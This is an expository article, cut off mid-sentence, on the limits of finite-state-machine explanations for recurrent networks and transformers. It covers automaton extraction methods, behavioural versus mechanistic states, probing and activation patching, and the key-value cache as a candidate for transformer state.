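# Limits of state-machine explanations for transformers and other non-recurrent networks

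## Finite-state machines, recurrent networks and transformers

A finite-state machine is always in one of a finite number of states and moves between them by a fixed rule as it reads symbols. Since the late 1980s, researchers have used such machines to explain recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a vector of numbers from each step to the next. The machines are appealing mostly because they are small. A diagram with five circles and ten arrows can stand in for thousands of learned numbers, and a person can work out by hand what it does on a new input.

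Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, do not pass a single vector from one symbol to the next as recurrent networks do. It is therefore unclear what the circles in a state-machine diagram would correspond to inside a transformer. It is also unclear what being "in a state" would mean for a transformer unless "state" is defined first.

### The parity machine

A finite-state machine, or automaton, consists of a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, a start state, a transition function δ that maps the current state and one input symbol to the next state, and an output for each state. This type, in which the output depends only on the current state, is called a Moore machine after Edward F. Moore, who described it in 1956. In the main alternative, the Mealy machine, the output also depends on the incoming symbol. A machine whose only outputs are "accept"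 and "reject" sorts all strings into two sets and is usually called a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA.

The smallest interesting case is parity: deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Two states are enough.

| Current state | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | "even" | even | odd |
| odd | "odd" | odd | even |

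On the string 1 0 1 1, the machine starts in the even state and then moves through odd, odd, even and odd. The last output is correct because the string has three ones. The machine retains only one bit. It does not record the string's length or the positions of the ones, which do not affect any later output.

### The recurrent update

Write $q_t$ for the machine's state after $t$ symbols and $\sigma_t$ for the symbol at step $t$. The whole run of the machine comes from repeating one equation:

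$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

A recurrent network repeats this one:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector that represents the symbol at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state (the fixed-size vector that the network passes on), and $g$ is a function whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same at every step. The two equations have the same form. *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2021) matches the hidden vectors to the states and the initial vector $h_0$ to the start state, with a small classifier on the last vector supplying the accept-or-reject output.

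Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) make a stronger claim in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, that a recurrent network with fixed weights is an infinite semiautomaton, meaning a state machine without outputs. It differs from a finite one only because $h_t$ can take any value in a continuous space. A recurrent network can therefore copy any finite machine if $g$ is flexible enough to represent δ. Each state has its own vector, and $g$ maps the current state's vector to the next state's vector.

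A hidden state of one number is enough to track parity. With $h_0 = 0$ and $h_t = |h_{t-1} - x_t|$, where $x_t$ is the input symbol (0 or 1), the input 1 0 1 1 gives the states 1, 1, 0, 1, which mean odd, odd, even, odd. A trained network would have less exact values, such as 0.97 and 0.04, but the rule would still work because reading a 1 swaps the region near 1 with the region near 0. For example, it takes 0.97 to 0.03. Trained networks have been found to do something similar. Weiss cites work by Cleeremans and colleagues from 1989 in which simple recurrent networks were trained on a language that a finite automaton can recognise, and their hidden vectors formed groups that resembled the states of an automaton for that language. The procedures for extracting a machine from a trained network build on this clustering.

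The equation implies that the first $t$ symbols can influence what the network does after step $t$ only through $h_t$. So if two strings lead to the same hidden vector, the network will process any further symbols identically after either one.

### One transformer layer

A recurrent network cannot compute $h_t$ before it has $h_{t-1}$, so it cannot process the positions of a training sequence in parallel. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence for this reason in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They built the transformer for translation, with one stack of layers to encode the source sentence and another to produce the output. Most language models now keep only the second stack, which is the version described below.

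A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in the parity task the tokens are just 0 and 1. It then gives each token a vector, and each layer changes the vector at each position only by adding to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions, one from attention and one from a small feed-forward network.

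Attention moves information between positions. From the residual stream at each position, learned matrices compute three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the layer takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. A large dot product means that position $j$ will count for a lot. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

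$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\text{query}_i \cdot \text{key}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(\text{query}_i \cdot \text{key}_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, \text{value}_j$$

The number $d$ is the length of the keys. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because they suspect that very large scores would make the gradient almost zero during training. The causal restriction $j \le i$ means that a position reads only from itself and earlier positions. The computation enforces this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

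Suppose the input is 1 0 1 1, all scores are equal, and the value at each position is the symbol itself. Each of the four positions then has weight 1/4 in the update of the last one, and the output there is 3/4, the share of ones so far. The string 0 1 1 1 also gives 3/4, because an average does not depend on order. No choice of weights in a single layer would distinguish the two strings as long as the vectors carry only the identity of the symbol. Vaswani and colleagues therefore add a position vector, made of sines and cosines of different frequencies, to each token's vector at the bottom of the stack. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) points out that models with a causal restriction can also derive position from attention itself. If only the first token carries a mark and a head spreads its weight evenly, the output at position $i$ is $1/i$, which identifies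 the position.

Each layer has several attention heads, which compute these averages in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. After attention, the feed-forward network applies two matrices, with a simple non-linear function between them, to each position separately, using the same weights at every position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at each position into scores for the possible outputs.

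The number of layers in a transformer does not depend on the input. The original model had six in each stack. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a more recent model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. That model uses the same 32 layers whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, while a recurrent network takes one more sequential step for every added symbol. Passing through successive layers also differs from repeating a recurrent step. Liu and colleagues stress that a transformer shares its weights across positions but each layer has its own, so no single function $g$ repeats from one layer to the next.

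A transformer could still run the parity machine by performing one transition in each layer. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) notes that a transformer of depth $N$ can simulate a DFA for $N$ steps. With 32 layers, this method handles at most 32 symbols. A 32-layer transformer that gets parity right on strings of several hundred symbols, in one pass, must be using a different method.

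### Behavioural and mechanistic states

Saying that a network is "in the odd state" after the input 1 0 1 1 can make either of two claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

The weaker claim concerns outputs. Two prefixes are equivalent if, whatever string is appended to both, the outputs afterwards agree. A behavioural state is a class of equivalent prefixes. For parity, 1 and 1 0 1 1 are equivalent because both have an odd number of ones and any continuation adds the same number to each. The prefixes 1 and 1 1 are not equivalent because their outputs differ before anything is appended. This gives two classes, matching the two states of the parity machine. In general, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a DFA can recognise a set of strings exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such DFA has one state per class.

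Every system that maps strings to outputs has behavioural states, whatever its internals, though it may have infinitely many. The rule "as many a's as b's", for example, needs a separate state for every possible surplus. Behavioural states can also be hard to detect. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room is a legal move. Any two boards with no full column allow the same next moves, so only a longer sequence of moves, which fills a column on one board but not the other, can distinguish them. A model that picks columns at random contains no information about the board, yet with columns 1,000 deep it proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

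The stronger claim is that the network has a mechanistic state, meaning a variable that it stores, updates at each step and relies on for everything it does later. The hidden state of a recurrent network meets this definition by construction.

Two ordinary computer programs can behave identically but work differently inside. Program A keeps one bit and flips it whenever it reads a 1. Program B keeps the entire string and, each time it has to answer, counts the ones from the beginning and checks whether the total is odd. Their outputs are always the same, so they have the same behavioural states and the same two-state machine describes both. Suppose we intervene after the third symbol of 1 0 1 1, when the correct answer is "even". Changing A's bit to "odd" makes its fourth answer and every later answer wrong. B has no such bit, and changing its third answer doesn't affect the fourth, because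 B counts the ones in the string again. To change B's later answers, we have to alter a stored symbol, which is impossible in A because it doesn't store the symbols.

Someone who knows the behavioural states can thus predict that replacing a prefix with an equivalent one will leave all later outputs unchanged, but can't predict the effect of editing the network's internals. This is true even if the network prints the machine's complete state sequence, which is a stricter test than getting the last answer right but still a test of outputs. The classes of equivalent prefixes are also defined by the network's own behaviour, and may differ from those of the task. If a network computes parity correctly on strings of up to 40 symbols and guesses on longer ones, the two-state parity machine misdescribes it, but no test on strings of up to 40 symbols will show this.

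A mechanistic state supports stronger predictions. Replacing its value should make all later outputs follow from the new value, as if the history had been different. A single faulty update should make every later parity answer wrong until a second fault cancels it. If the update rule is accurate from both states, the length of the string should hardly affect accuracy.

At least one paper, *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026), seriously attempts to find a state of the second kind in transformers. It defines the state of an attention head as a table with an entry for every possible query. Each entry holds the running numerator and denominator of the weighted average. Every new token updates the table, and the table determines all the head's later behaviour. If numbers have limited precision, the table has finitely many possible values,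 so some finite-state machine reproduces the transformer exactly. But the result assumes that the transformer has no position vectors and sums in a fixed left-to-right order, and the machine may be astronomically large. A working transformer also never holds the full table. It computes the entry for the current query from its key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of the positions so far. This looks closer to program B than to program A.

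### Probes and patches

Most of the evidence about what information a network holds comes from two methods. One is the probe, a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train on a network's activations (the vectors it computes on the way to its output) to predict some quantity, such as the parity of the input so far. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

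Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the network with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. If the output moves towards the other run's answer, the activation carried something that the output depends on. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome", but with "Paris" after a vector from layer 20 of a run about the Eiffel Tower is inserted.

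In a recurrent network, the parity machine predicts the result of a patch exactly. For example, if the network runs on 1 0 1 1 and we replace its hidden state after the third symbol with the one from a run on 1 0 0, the new state means "odd". The last symbol is a 1, so the answer should be "even". The same experiment is much harder to interpret in a transformer. Patching the residual stream at position 3 in one layer leaves the vectors at positions 1 and 2 unchanged, and position 4 can still use those, along with any information it took from position 3 in lower layers. If the answer does not change, the patched vector may have contained no parity information, or the network may have obtained the parity another way. Ferrando and colleagues also note that later components sometimes compensate for a patch, which hides the role of the replaced part.

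A single patch therefore provides little evidence, and experiments that compare patterns of patches are more informative. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes several algorithms that correctly track a set of objects through a series of shuffles. For each algorithm, it predicts at which layers, and over how long a stretch of the input, a patch should change the answer.

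## How state machines are extracted from recurrent networks

Automaton extraction builds a finite-state machine meant to reproduce the behavior of a trained network. A recurrent network can reach far too many hidden vectors for each to count as a separate state, so an extraction method must group them into states. Methods differ mainly in how they group the vectors.

### Dividing hidden space into cells

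The clustering procedure of the early 1990s groups nearby vectors. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues applied it to networks with ten or fewer hidden neurons, each with a value between 0 and 1. They divided each neuron's range into $q$ equal intervals, which split the hidden space of $N$ neurons into $q^N$ cells, and treated each cell as a possible state.

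Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the search through these cells. It starts from the initial hidden vector, whose cell becomes the first state, and feeds the network each possible symbol. For each symbol, it adds an arrow from the current state to the cell where the next vector lands. If that cell is new, it becomes a state, and the search later continues from the first vector that landed there. The search stops when every state has an arrow for every symbol, usually long before it has visited all the cells. A standard minimisation algorithm then merges any states that give the same results for every continuation.

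A parity network might have one hidden number that starts at 0, moves to 0.97 on the first 1, to 0.04 on the second and to 0.96 on the third, and does not change on zeros. With $q = 2$, the values 0 and 0.04 share the lower cell and the other two share the upper cell. The search records four transitions and returns the two-state parity machine. With $q = 40$, the cells are 0.025 wide, so 0 and 0.04 fall into different cells and the machine has three states. Two of them represent "even", and minimisation merges them.

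The choice of $q$ matters more for larger networks. Giles and colleagues trained networks on strings from a randomly generated ten-state machine that they had not looked at. From a network with six hidden neurons, they recovered exactly that machine at $q$ = 2, 3 and 4. The machines from other values of $q$ all differed from one another, and most had more than 100 states. Omlin and Giles therefore recommend raising $q$ from 2 and keeping the first machine that classifies every training string correctly. They tested this rule on 25 networks with eight hidden neurons, each trained on 1,000 strings from another ten-state machine. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks misclassified 4.59% on average, while the machines chosen by the rule misclassified 0.02%. Machines extracted at higher values of $q$, which also fitted the training strings, misclassified 4.41%.

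This is an excellent result for recovering the grammar behind the data, but a less satisfactory one for explaining the network. The extracted machine is almost never wrong, so it must disagree with a network that is wrong on 4.59% of strings. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to an internal representation that becomes less stable as strings get longer. The machine has no such drift because each cell has a single representative vector, so it describes what the network would do if its states were exact.

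For a long time, it was unclear why hidden vectors form groups. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied this by training a recurrent layer of 100 units to compute parity on every string of up to ten symbols. After each pass through the data, they extracted a machine by treating the hidden vectors as states and merging those that coincided. The machine first grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until their number was finite, and the network then computed parity correctly on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

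Their explanation relies on continuity. Suppose two prefixes require the same answers from then on, and the network already gets them right for one prefix. Moving the other prefix's vector closer to the first then also moves its outputs towards the right answers, so gradient descent tends to pull the vectors together. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged in the experiment agreed on every future output. Merging requires enough training data and small initial weights, and even then it was incomplete. The final machine had many more than two states, although it minimised to two. The network kept several distinct vectors that all meant "odd". Minimisation makes the diagram readable but hides the distinction between these vectors.

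### Learning the machine from queries

A grid of cells is impractical for large networks because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With two intervals per neuron, eight neurons give 256 cells and 50 neurons give about $10^{15}$. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) avoids the grid by using the network as a teacher for L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a DFA from two kinds of query. A membership query returns whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query takes a complete DFA and returns a string on which it and the network differ, if there is one.

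L\* records the answers in an observation table. Each row is a prefix, each column is a suffix, and each entry is the network's output on the prefix followed by the suffix. For a parity network, the table starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix, and the entry is "even". L\* then tests both one-symbol extensions. The string 0 gives "even", like the empty prefix. The string 1 gives "odd", which matches no existing row, so 1 becomes a second state. Its extensions 1 0 and 1 1 give "odd" and "even", which both match existing rows. Every transition now has a destination, so L\* can propose the two-state parity machine after five membership queries.

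The suffixes matter when the first proposal is wrong. For example, a faulty network might output "odd" only if the string contains exactly one 1. It gives the same output as the parity network on all five strings, so L\* proposes the parity machine again. The string 1 1 1 is a counterexample, because the machine outputs "odd" and the network outputs "even". The machine had placed 1 1 in the same state as the empty prefix, but the network gives different outputs when a 1 is appended to each, so L\* adds the suffix 1 as a new column.

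| Prefix | Parity network | Faulty network | Faulty network with 1 appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | even | even | odd |
| 1 | odd | odd | even |
| 0 | even | even | odd |
| 1 0 | odd | odd | even |
| 1 1 | even | even | even |

In the last two columns, the row for 1 1 matches neither existing state, so it becomes a third state, meaning "more than one 1". The new machine describes the faulty network correctly. The rows are behavioural states in the sense of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, except that L\* compares prefixes using only a short list of suffixes, while the theorem uses every possible suffix.

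One run of the network answers a membership query, but equivalence queries are hard because nobody can check infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues use the hidden space to look for counterexamples. They start with one cell that covers the entire space, then run the network and the proposed machine together, one step at a time, pairing each cell with the machine's current state. In the parity network, the initial vector 0 pairs the cell with "even". After a 1, the vector 0.97 lies in the same cell, but the machine has moved to "odd".

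One cell cannot stand for two different states, so either the machine or the division into cells is wrong. The proposed machine has no redundant states, so some suffix must produce different outputs from the two states (here the empty suffix does). The method appends that suffix to both prefixes and runs the resulting strings through the network. If the network's output for either string contradicts the machine, that string is a counterexample for L\*. In the parity case the network's outputs agree with the machine, so the division into cells is wrong, and the method fits a classifier that splits the cell between 0 and 0.97. The method then restarts the comparison, finds no conflict, and accepts the machine.

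In practice, the first split cuts along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most. It creates many cells at once so that the method, which starts from one cell, is less likely to accept a very small, wrong machine. Each later split adds a single cell.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two common recurrent designs, the GRU (gated recurrent unit) and the LSTM (long short-term memory), which use learned gates to control how much of the hidden state each step overwrites. They first trained GRUs on the Tomita grammars, a benchmark of seven small languages of zeros and ones, and recovered the correct machine for each in under two seconds. They then trained GRUs on random ten-state machines over three symbols, with three networks for each hidden size, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds.

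| Units per layer | States in the three extracted machines | Time | Agreement with the network on strings of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11, 11, 155 | stopped at 30 s | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10, 11, 11 | 11 s on average | 99.9% |
| 500 | 10, 10, 10 | stopped at 30 s | 99.9% |

On the same networks, the grid method of Omlin and Giles had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states. The agreement figures are also more useful than those from the 1990s because they compare each machine with its network rather than with the grammar.

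The method works less well when a network has learned something messy, which is common. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Extraction showed within seconds that it wrongly accepted "25.net". L\* later proposed a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the run ended without a usable result. Another LSTM, also with perfect test accuracy, learned strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among lowercase letters. L\* proposed the correct machine for that language after 9.5 seconds, but a further 85 seconds of searching showed that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". If the search had stopped at the first result, the network's error would have been missed.

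Acceptance also does not prove that the machine and the network are equivalent. In one run on an LSTM, the method accepted a two-state machine that matched the network poorly, although the target language needed five states.

### From hidden vectors to a program

A diagram with thousands of arrows explains little, even if it is exact. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a few lines of Python. Its method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), searches for the smallest recurrent network that solves a task with perfect test accuracy, then simplifies the network's weights. If the update is $h_i = W h_{i-1} + V x_i + b$, any invertible matrix $A$ gives an equivalent network with hidden vectors $A h_i$ and recurrent weights $A W A^{-1}$, provided the output layer compensates. Training from random weights produces an arbitrary one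 of these equivalent networks. MIPS chooses one in which the hidden numbers interact as little as possible, and rounds every weight within 0.01 of an integer.

Next it looks for bits or integers in the hidden vectors. Binary addition is the clearest case. The network reads one digit of each number per step, starting with the lowest, and 10,000 of its hidden vectors fall into four tight clusters. Four clusters can encode two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. One bit, $a$, turns out to be the output digit and the other, $b$, the carry. With input digits $c$ and $d$, the update is

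$$a_t = b_{t-1} \oplus c_t \oplus d_t, \qquad b_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b_{t-1} + c_t + d_t > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\oplus$ is addition without a carry. To add 3 and 1, the network reads the digit pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The output digits are 0, 0 and 1, which is 4 written from the lowest digit, and the carries are 1, 1 and 0. As a state machine this takes four states and sixteen arrows, and the two formulas generate all sixteen. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers the program. Whether the network does the same on untested inputs is still an empirical matter.

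In other tasks the vectors form a regular lattice, which MIPS converts to integers. If one hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. A program with an integer variable can keep a running total, which no machine with a fixed number of states can do for inputs of every length.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including parity. Michaud and colleagues had already removed every task that their recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, so the other 30 are failures of extraction. Some of these tasks need only small state machines. For example, MIPS recovered cumulative addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, which needs only four states. They describe many of the failures as near misses and name noise as one main cause. In a task about the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers, the vectors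 almost form a lattice, but MIPS assigns the wrong integer to a few of them. These errors carry over into the lookup table, so the search for an exact formula fails, even though a person could work out the rule from the same table.

### Counting and continuous quantities

Michaud and colleagues found a different cause for the failures on three majority tasks, in which the network must output the integer it has seen most often so far. With only zeros and ones, the network just needs to track how far one count is ahead of the other, but as with the rule "as many a's as b's", no finite machine can do this for inputs of every length. The networks used continuous variables for these tasks, which MIPS cannot represent. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding floating-point variables to the programs.

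An LSTM is especially well suited to counting. Besides its output vector, it carries a memory cell, each entry of which follows the rule

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1. If both gates stay near 1, and $g_t$ is near 1 for an opening bracket and near −1 for a closing one, then $c_t$ is approximately the number of brackets still open. A GRU replaces its old value with a weighted average of that value and a new one between −1 and 1, so any count must fit in a fixed interval, where large counts become hard to tell apart.

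Weiss and colleagues ran their extraction on an LSTM and a GRU trained on balanced brackets nested up to 11 deep. The first machine L\* produced handled shallow nesting, and each counterexample then raised the depth, usually by one level. After 400 seconds the machines reached depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. A machine for depth $n$ needs $n + 2$ states: one for each number of open brackets from 0 to $n$, and one for strings that can no longer balance. If a network had a perfect counter, the sequence of machines would never end, and none of them would contain the rule "add one, subtract one" that generates the sequence. The GRU had no perfect counter, since it accepted an unbalanced string that the search found near the end. It is unknown whether the LSTM had one, because L\* uses only the network's outputs and the experiment did not examine the memory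 cell.

Other recurrent networks have also gone beyond finite-state machines. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes networks that learn to predict context-free languages, such as the language of balanced brackets, through continuous movement in hidden space.

One reply is to extract a richer kind of machine. A weighted automaton keeps a vector of weights over its states and has a matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$. It assigns a number to every string:

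$$\text{value}(\sigma_1 \ldots \sigma_n) = \alpha\, A_{\sigma_1} \cdots A_{\sigma_n}\, \beta$$

where $\alpha$ is a row of starting weights and $\beta$ a column of final weights. Two states are enough to count ones. Let $\alpha = (1, 0)$ and $\beta = (0, 1)^\top$, let the symbol 0 leave the weights unchanged, and let the symbol 1 add the first weight to the second. After three ones the weights are (1, 3), and the value is 3. If the symbol 0 subtracts the first weight from the second instead, the sign of the value tells which symbol is in the majority.

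A probabilistic automaton is a weighted automaton whose weights are probabilities, so its state vector is a distribution over states. This suits networks that predict the next symbol. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, list clustering-based methods for extracting weighted automata, probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models. Their own method extracts lattice automata, which can read infinite alphabets such as vectors of floating-point numbers. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) handles nested structure with automata that read trees. It cites a 2021 study in which Barbot and colleagues extracted context-free grammars from recurrent networks in a similar way.

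Weighted automata cover more networks than ordinary state machines do, but their current condition can't be shown as a single state in a diagram. It is a list of numbers, as in the network, though the rules for updating it are simpler.

### Kolen's objection

John Kolen argued in the 1990s that clustering methods can return a finite-state machine for a system that has no finite set of states. In *Fool's Gold*, he uses "state" to mean a behavioural state, and two vectors that are close together in hidden space can correspond to different behavioural states.

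One of Kolen's examples is the rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part. Starting from 0.10, the rule gives 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.60, and starting from 0.11, it gives 0.22, 0.44, 0.88 and 0.76. If the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into thirds called A, B and C, both sequences pass through A, B and C in the first three steps, but at the fourth the first lands in B and the second in C. Dividing the interval into smaller cells only delays the split. Kolen also constructed a recurrent network with three hidden units that behaves this way. A thousand starting points within a radius of 0.01 began to produce different outputs at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network could reach. Omlin and Giles's clustering procedure would not detect this, because it follows only the first vector to land in each cell.

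Kolen's other argument uses an observer who watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left (l) or the right (r). Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly equal length. Together, the strings from wheels of many speeds form a context-free language. If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, the same wheels produce a language that no context-free grammar can generate. The wheels have not changed, so the complexity must come from how the observer divides the circle.

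The examples show that extraction can mislead, but neither involves a network trained on a formal language. There is evidence that extraction is more reliable for networks that have learned such a language well. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network which robustly models a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its hidden space to correspond to the target machine. The merging vectors that van Rossem and Saxe observed are consistent with this result. Kolen's objection is therefore strongest where a network has learned its task imperfectly, or where no finite machine can perform the task.

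Some researchers responded by making the network more discrete. Das and Mozer treated each hidden vector as one of a finite set of states corrupted by noise, and had the network recover the clean state during training. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* continues this approach, changing the architecture and the training so that an accurate transducer (a state machine that writes an output string) is easier to extract. Kolen accepted that the objection hardly matters if the network is only a means of finding a machine. But success with these more discrete networks is weak evidence about ordinary ones, which are not designed or trained to have discrete states.

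In the L\*-based method of Weiss and colleagues, the states come from the observation table, and the division of hidden space only helps to find counterexamples. Every state in the final machine corresponds to a difference in the network's outputs on actual strings, so a poor division can make the search stop too early but cannot add spurious states. These states come close to the behavioural states that Kolen asked for, but the extracted machine need not match how the network stores information. Membership queries use only outputs, so researchers can apply them just as easily to a transformer. The equivalence check also needs a single vector that summarises the prefix and changes with each new symbol.

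## What takes the place of the hidden state in a transformer

In a recurrent network, the hidden state is such a vector. It has three properties that extraction methods rely on.

A recurrent network's hidden state is sufficient, meaning that the past affects later steps only through it, so two prefixes that lead to the same vector can be merged. It also has a fixed size, so the vectors reached after 3 symbols and after 300 are points in the same space and can fall into the same cell. Finally, the same rule updates it at every step. Omlin and Giles's search tries each symbol once from each cell and draws one arrow for it, which makes sense only if the same arrow applies whenever the network returns to that cell.

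No usual candidate in a transformer meets all three conditions in the way that extraction needs.

| Candidate | Holds everything the future depends on | Fixed size | One rule updates it at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of a recurrent network | yes | yes | yes |
| Last-layer vector at the current position | no | yes | no |
| Classification vector in an encoder | no | yes | no |
| Key-value cache | yes | no | yes, but only by adding entries |
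| Full list of tokens in the context | yes | only once the context is full | yes, but every model has the same rule |

### The last-layer vector

The most obvious candidate is the last layer's output vector at the current position. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses these vectors as its state space because a single simple layer turns them into the output, as in a recurrent network. But the computations at later positions never take these vectors as input.

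Take a two-layer transformer that reads 1 0 1 1, and write $x_i^{(0)}$ for the vector that enters the first layer at position $i$, and $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ for the vectors that leave the first and second layers. The answer at position 4 comes from three operations:

- Layer 1 reads keys and values made from $x_1^{(0)}, \ldots, x_4^{(0)}$.
- Layer 2 reads keys and values made from $x_1^{(1)}, \ldots, x_4^{(1)}$.
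- The output matrix reads $x_4^{(2)}$.

The vector $x_3^{(2)}$ does not appear in this list. If we replace it with the corresponding vector from a run on 1 0 0, the third answer changes from "even" to "odd", but the fourth remains "odd". The same patch in a recurrent network would change the fourth answer too. Vectors from lower layers do reach later positions, but layer 2 at position 4 reads $x_1^{(1)}$, $x_2^{(1)}$ and $x_3^{(1)}$, so no single one of them contains everything the fourth answer depends on.

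When a language model generates text, each token it chooses becomes part of its next input. The last-layer vector influences later steps only through that token. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the vector has 768 numbers, while a choice among the model's 50,257 tokens conveys at most 15.6 bits. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats this vector as a summary of the current step and the key-value cache as the model's memory.

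### The classification vector in an encoder

An encoder has no causal restriction, so every position can attend to every other. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained encoders to accept or reject strings. They put a special token at the start of each string, passed its last-layer vector to a classifier, and treated that vector as the state.

Adding a symbol to the string can change the vectors at all positions, including the first, so the network processes 1 0 1 1 without using its result for 1 0 1. An arrow between the two classification vectors would connect the results of two separate runs and would not correspond to any operation inside the network. A function from the old vector and the new symbol to the new vector may not even exist, because two strings could share a classification vector but have different ones after the same symbol is added to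 both. Zhang and colleagues concede that there is no real transition and describe their state changes as a simulation.

### The key-value cache

The cache is a much better candidate. In a causal transformer, a new token leaves every vector at earlier positions unchanged, as Pakniyat (2026) proves in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*. The proof goes layer by layer. Each vector entering the first layer depends only on its token and position, so the earlier ones don't change. If the earlier vectors entering a layer are unchanged, so are their keys and values. The new token also has zero attention weight at earlier positions, so the vectors leaving the layer at those positions are unchanged too.

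The model can therefore compute each key and value once and keep it. If $X_n$ is the cache after $n$ tokens and $w$ is the next token, then

$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w)$$

where $\varphi$ computes a new key and value in every layer and appends them. The output after $w$ also depends only on $X_n$ and $w$. So the cache holds everything about the past that the future depends on.

Unlike a recurrent network's hidden state, the key-value cache grows with every token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each for every token. That makes 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token, or about 18 million after 1,000 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, a more recent model, *ManifoldKV* (2026) gives a cache size of 8.6 gigabytes at 64K tokens.

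The cache's growth is a bigger obstacle to extraction than its size. A parity transformer with these dimensions would have a cache of 18,432 numbers after the prefix 1 and 73,728 after 1 0 1 1. Both prefixes are in the same behavioural state, but no grid can put their caches in the same cell, because the caches have different numbers of dimensions. In Omlin and Giles's search, no arrow would lead back to a known cell. The search would produce a tree with a separate branch for every string, including 1,024 for the strings of ten symbols. Van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network also began as a tree, and training merged its branches, but caches of different lengths can't merge in this way.

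Pakniyat also calls the cache minimal, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient. If a transformer computes parity correctly, one bit about the past is enough to predict all its later answers.

### Recurrent networks with a growing state

Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, accept the growth and argue that a transformer is still a kind of recurrent network. They write layer $l$ of a recurrent network as

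$$x_t^{l+1},\, h_t^l = f^l(x_t^l,\, h_{t-1}^l)$$

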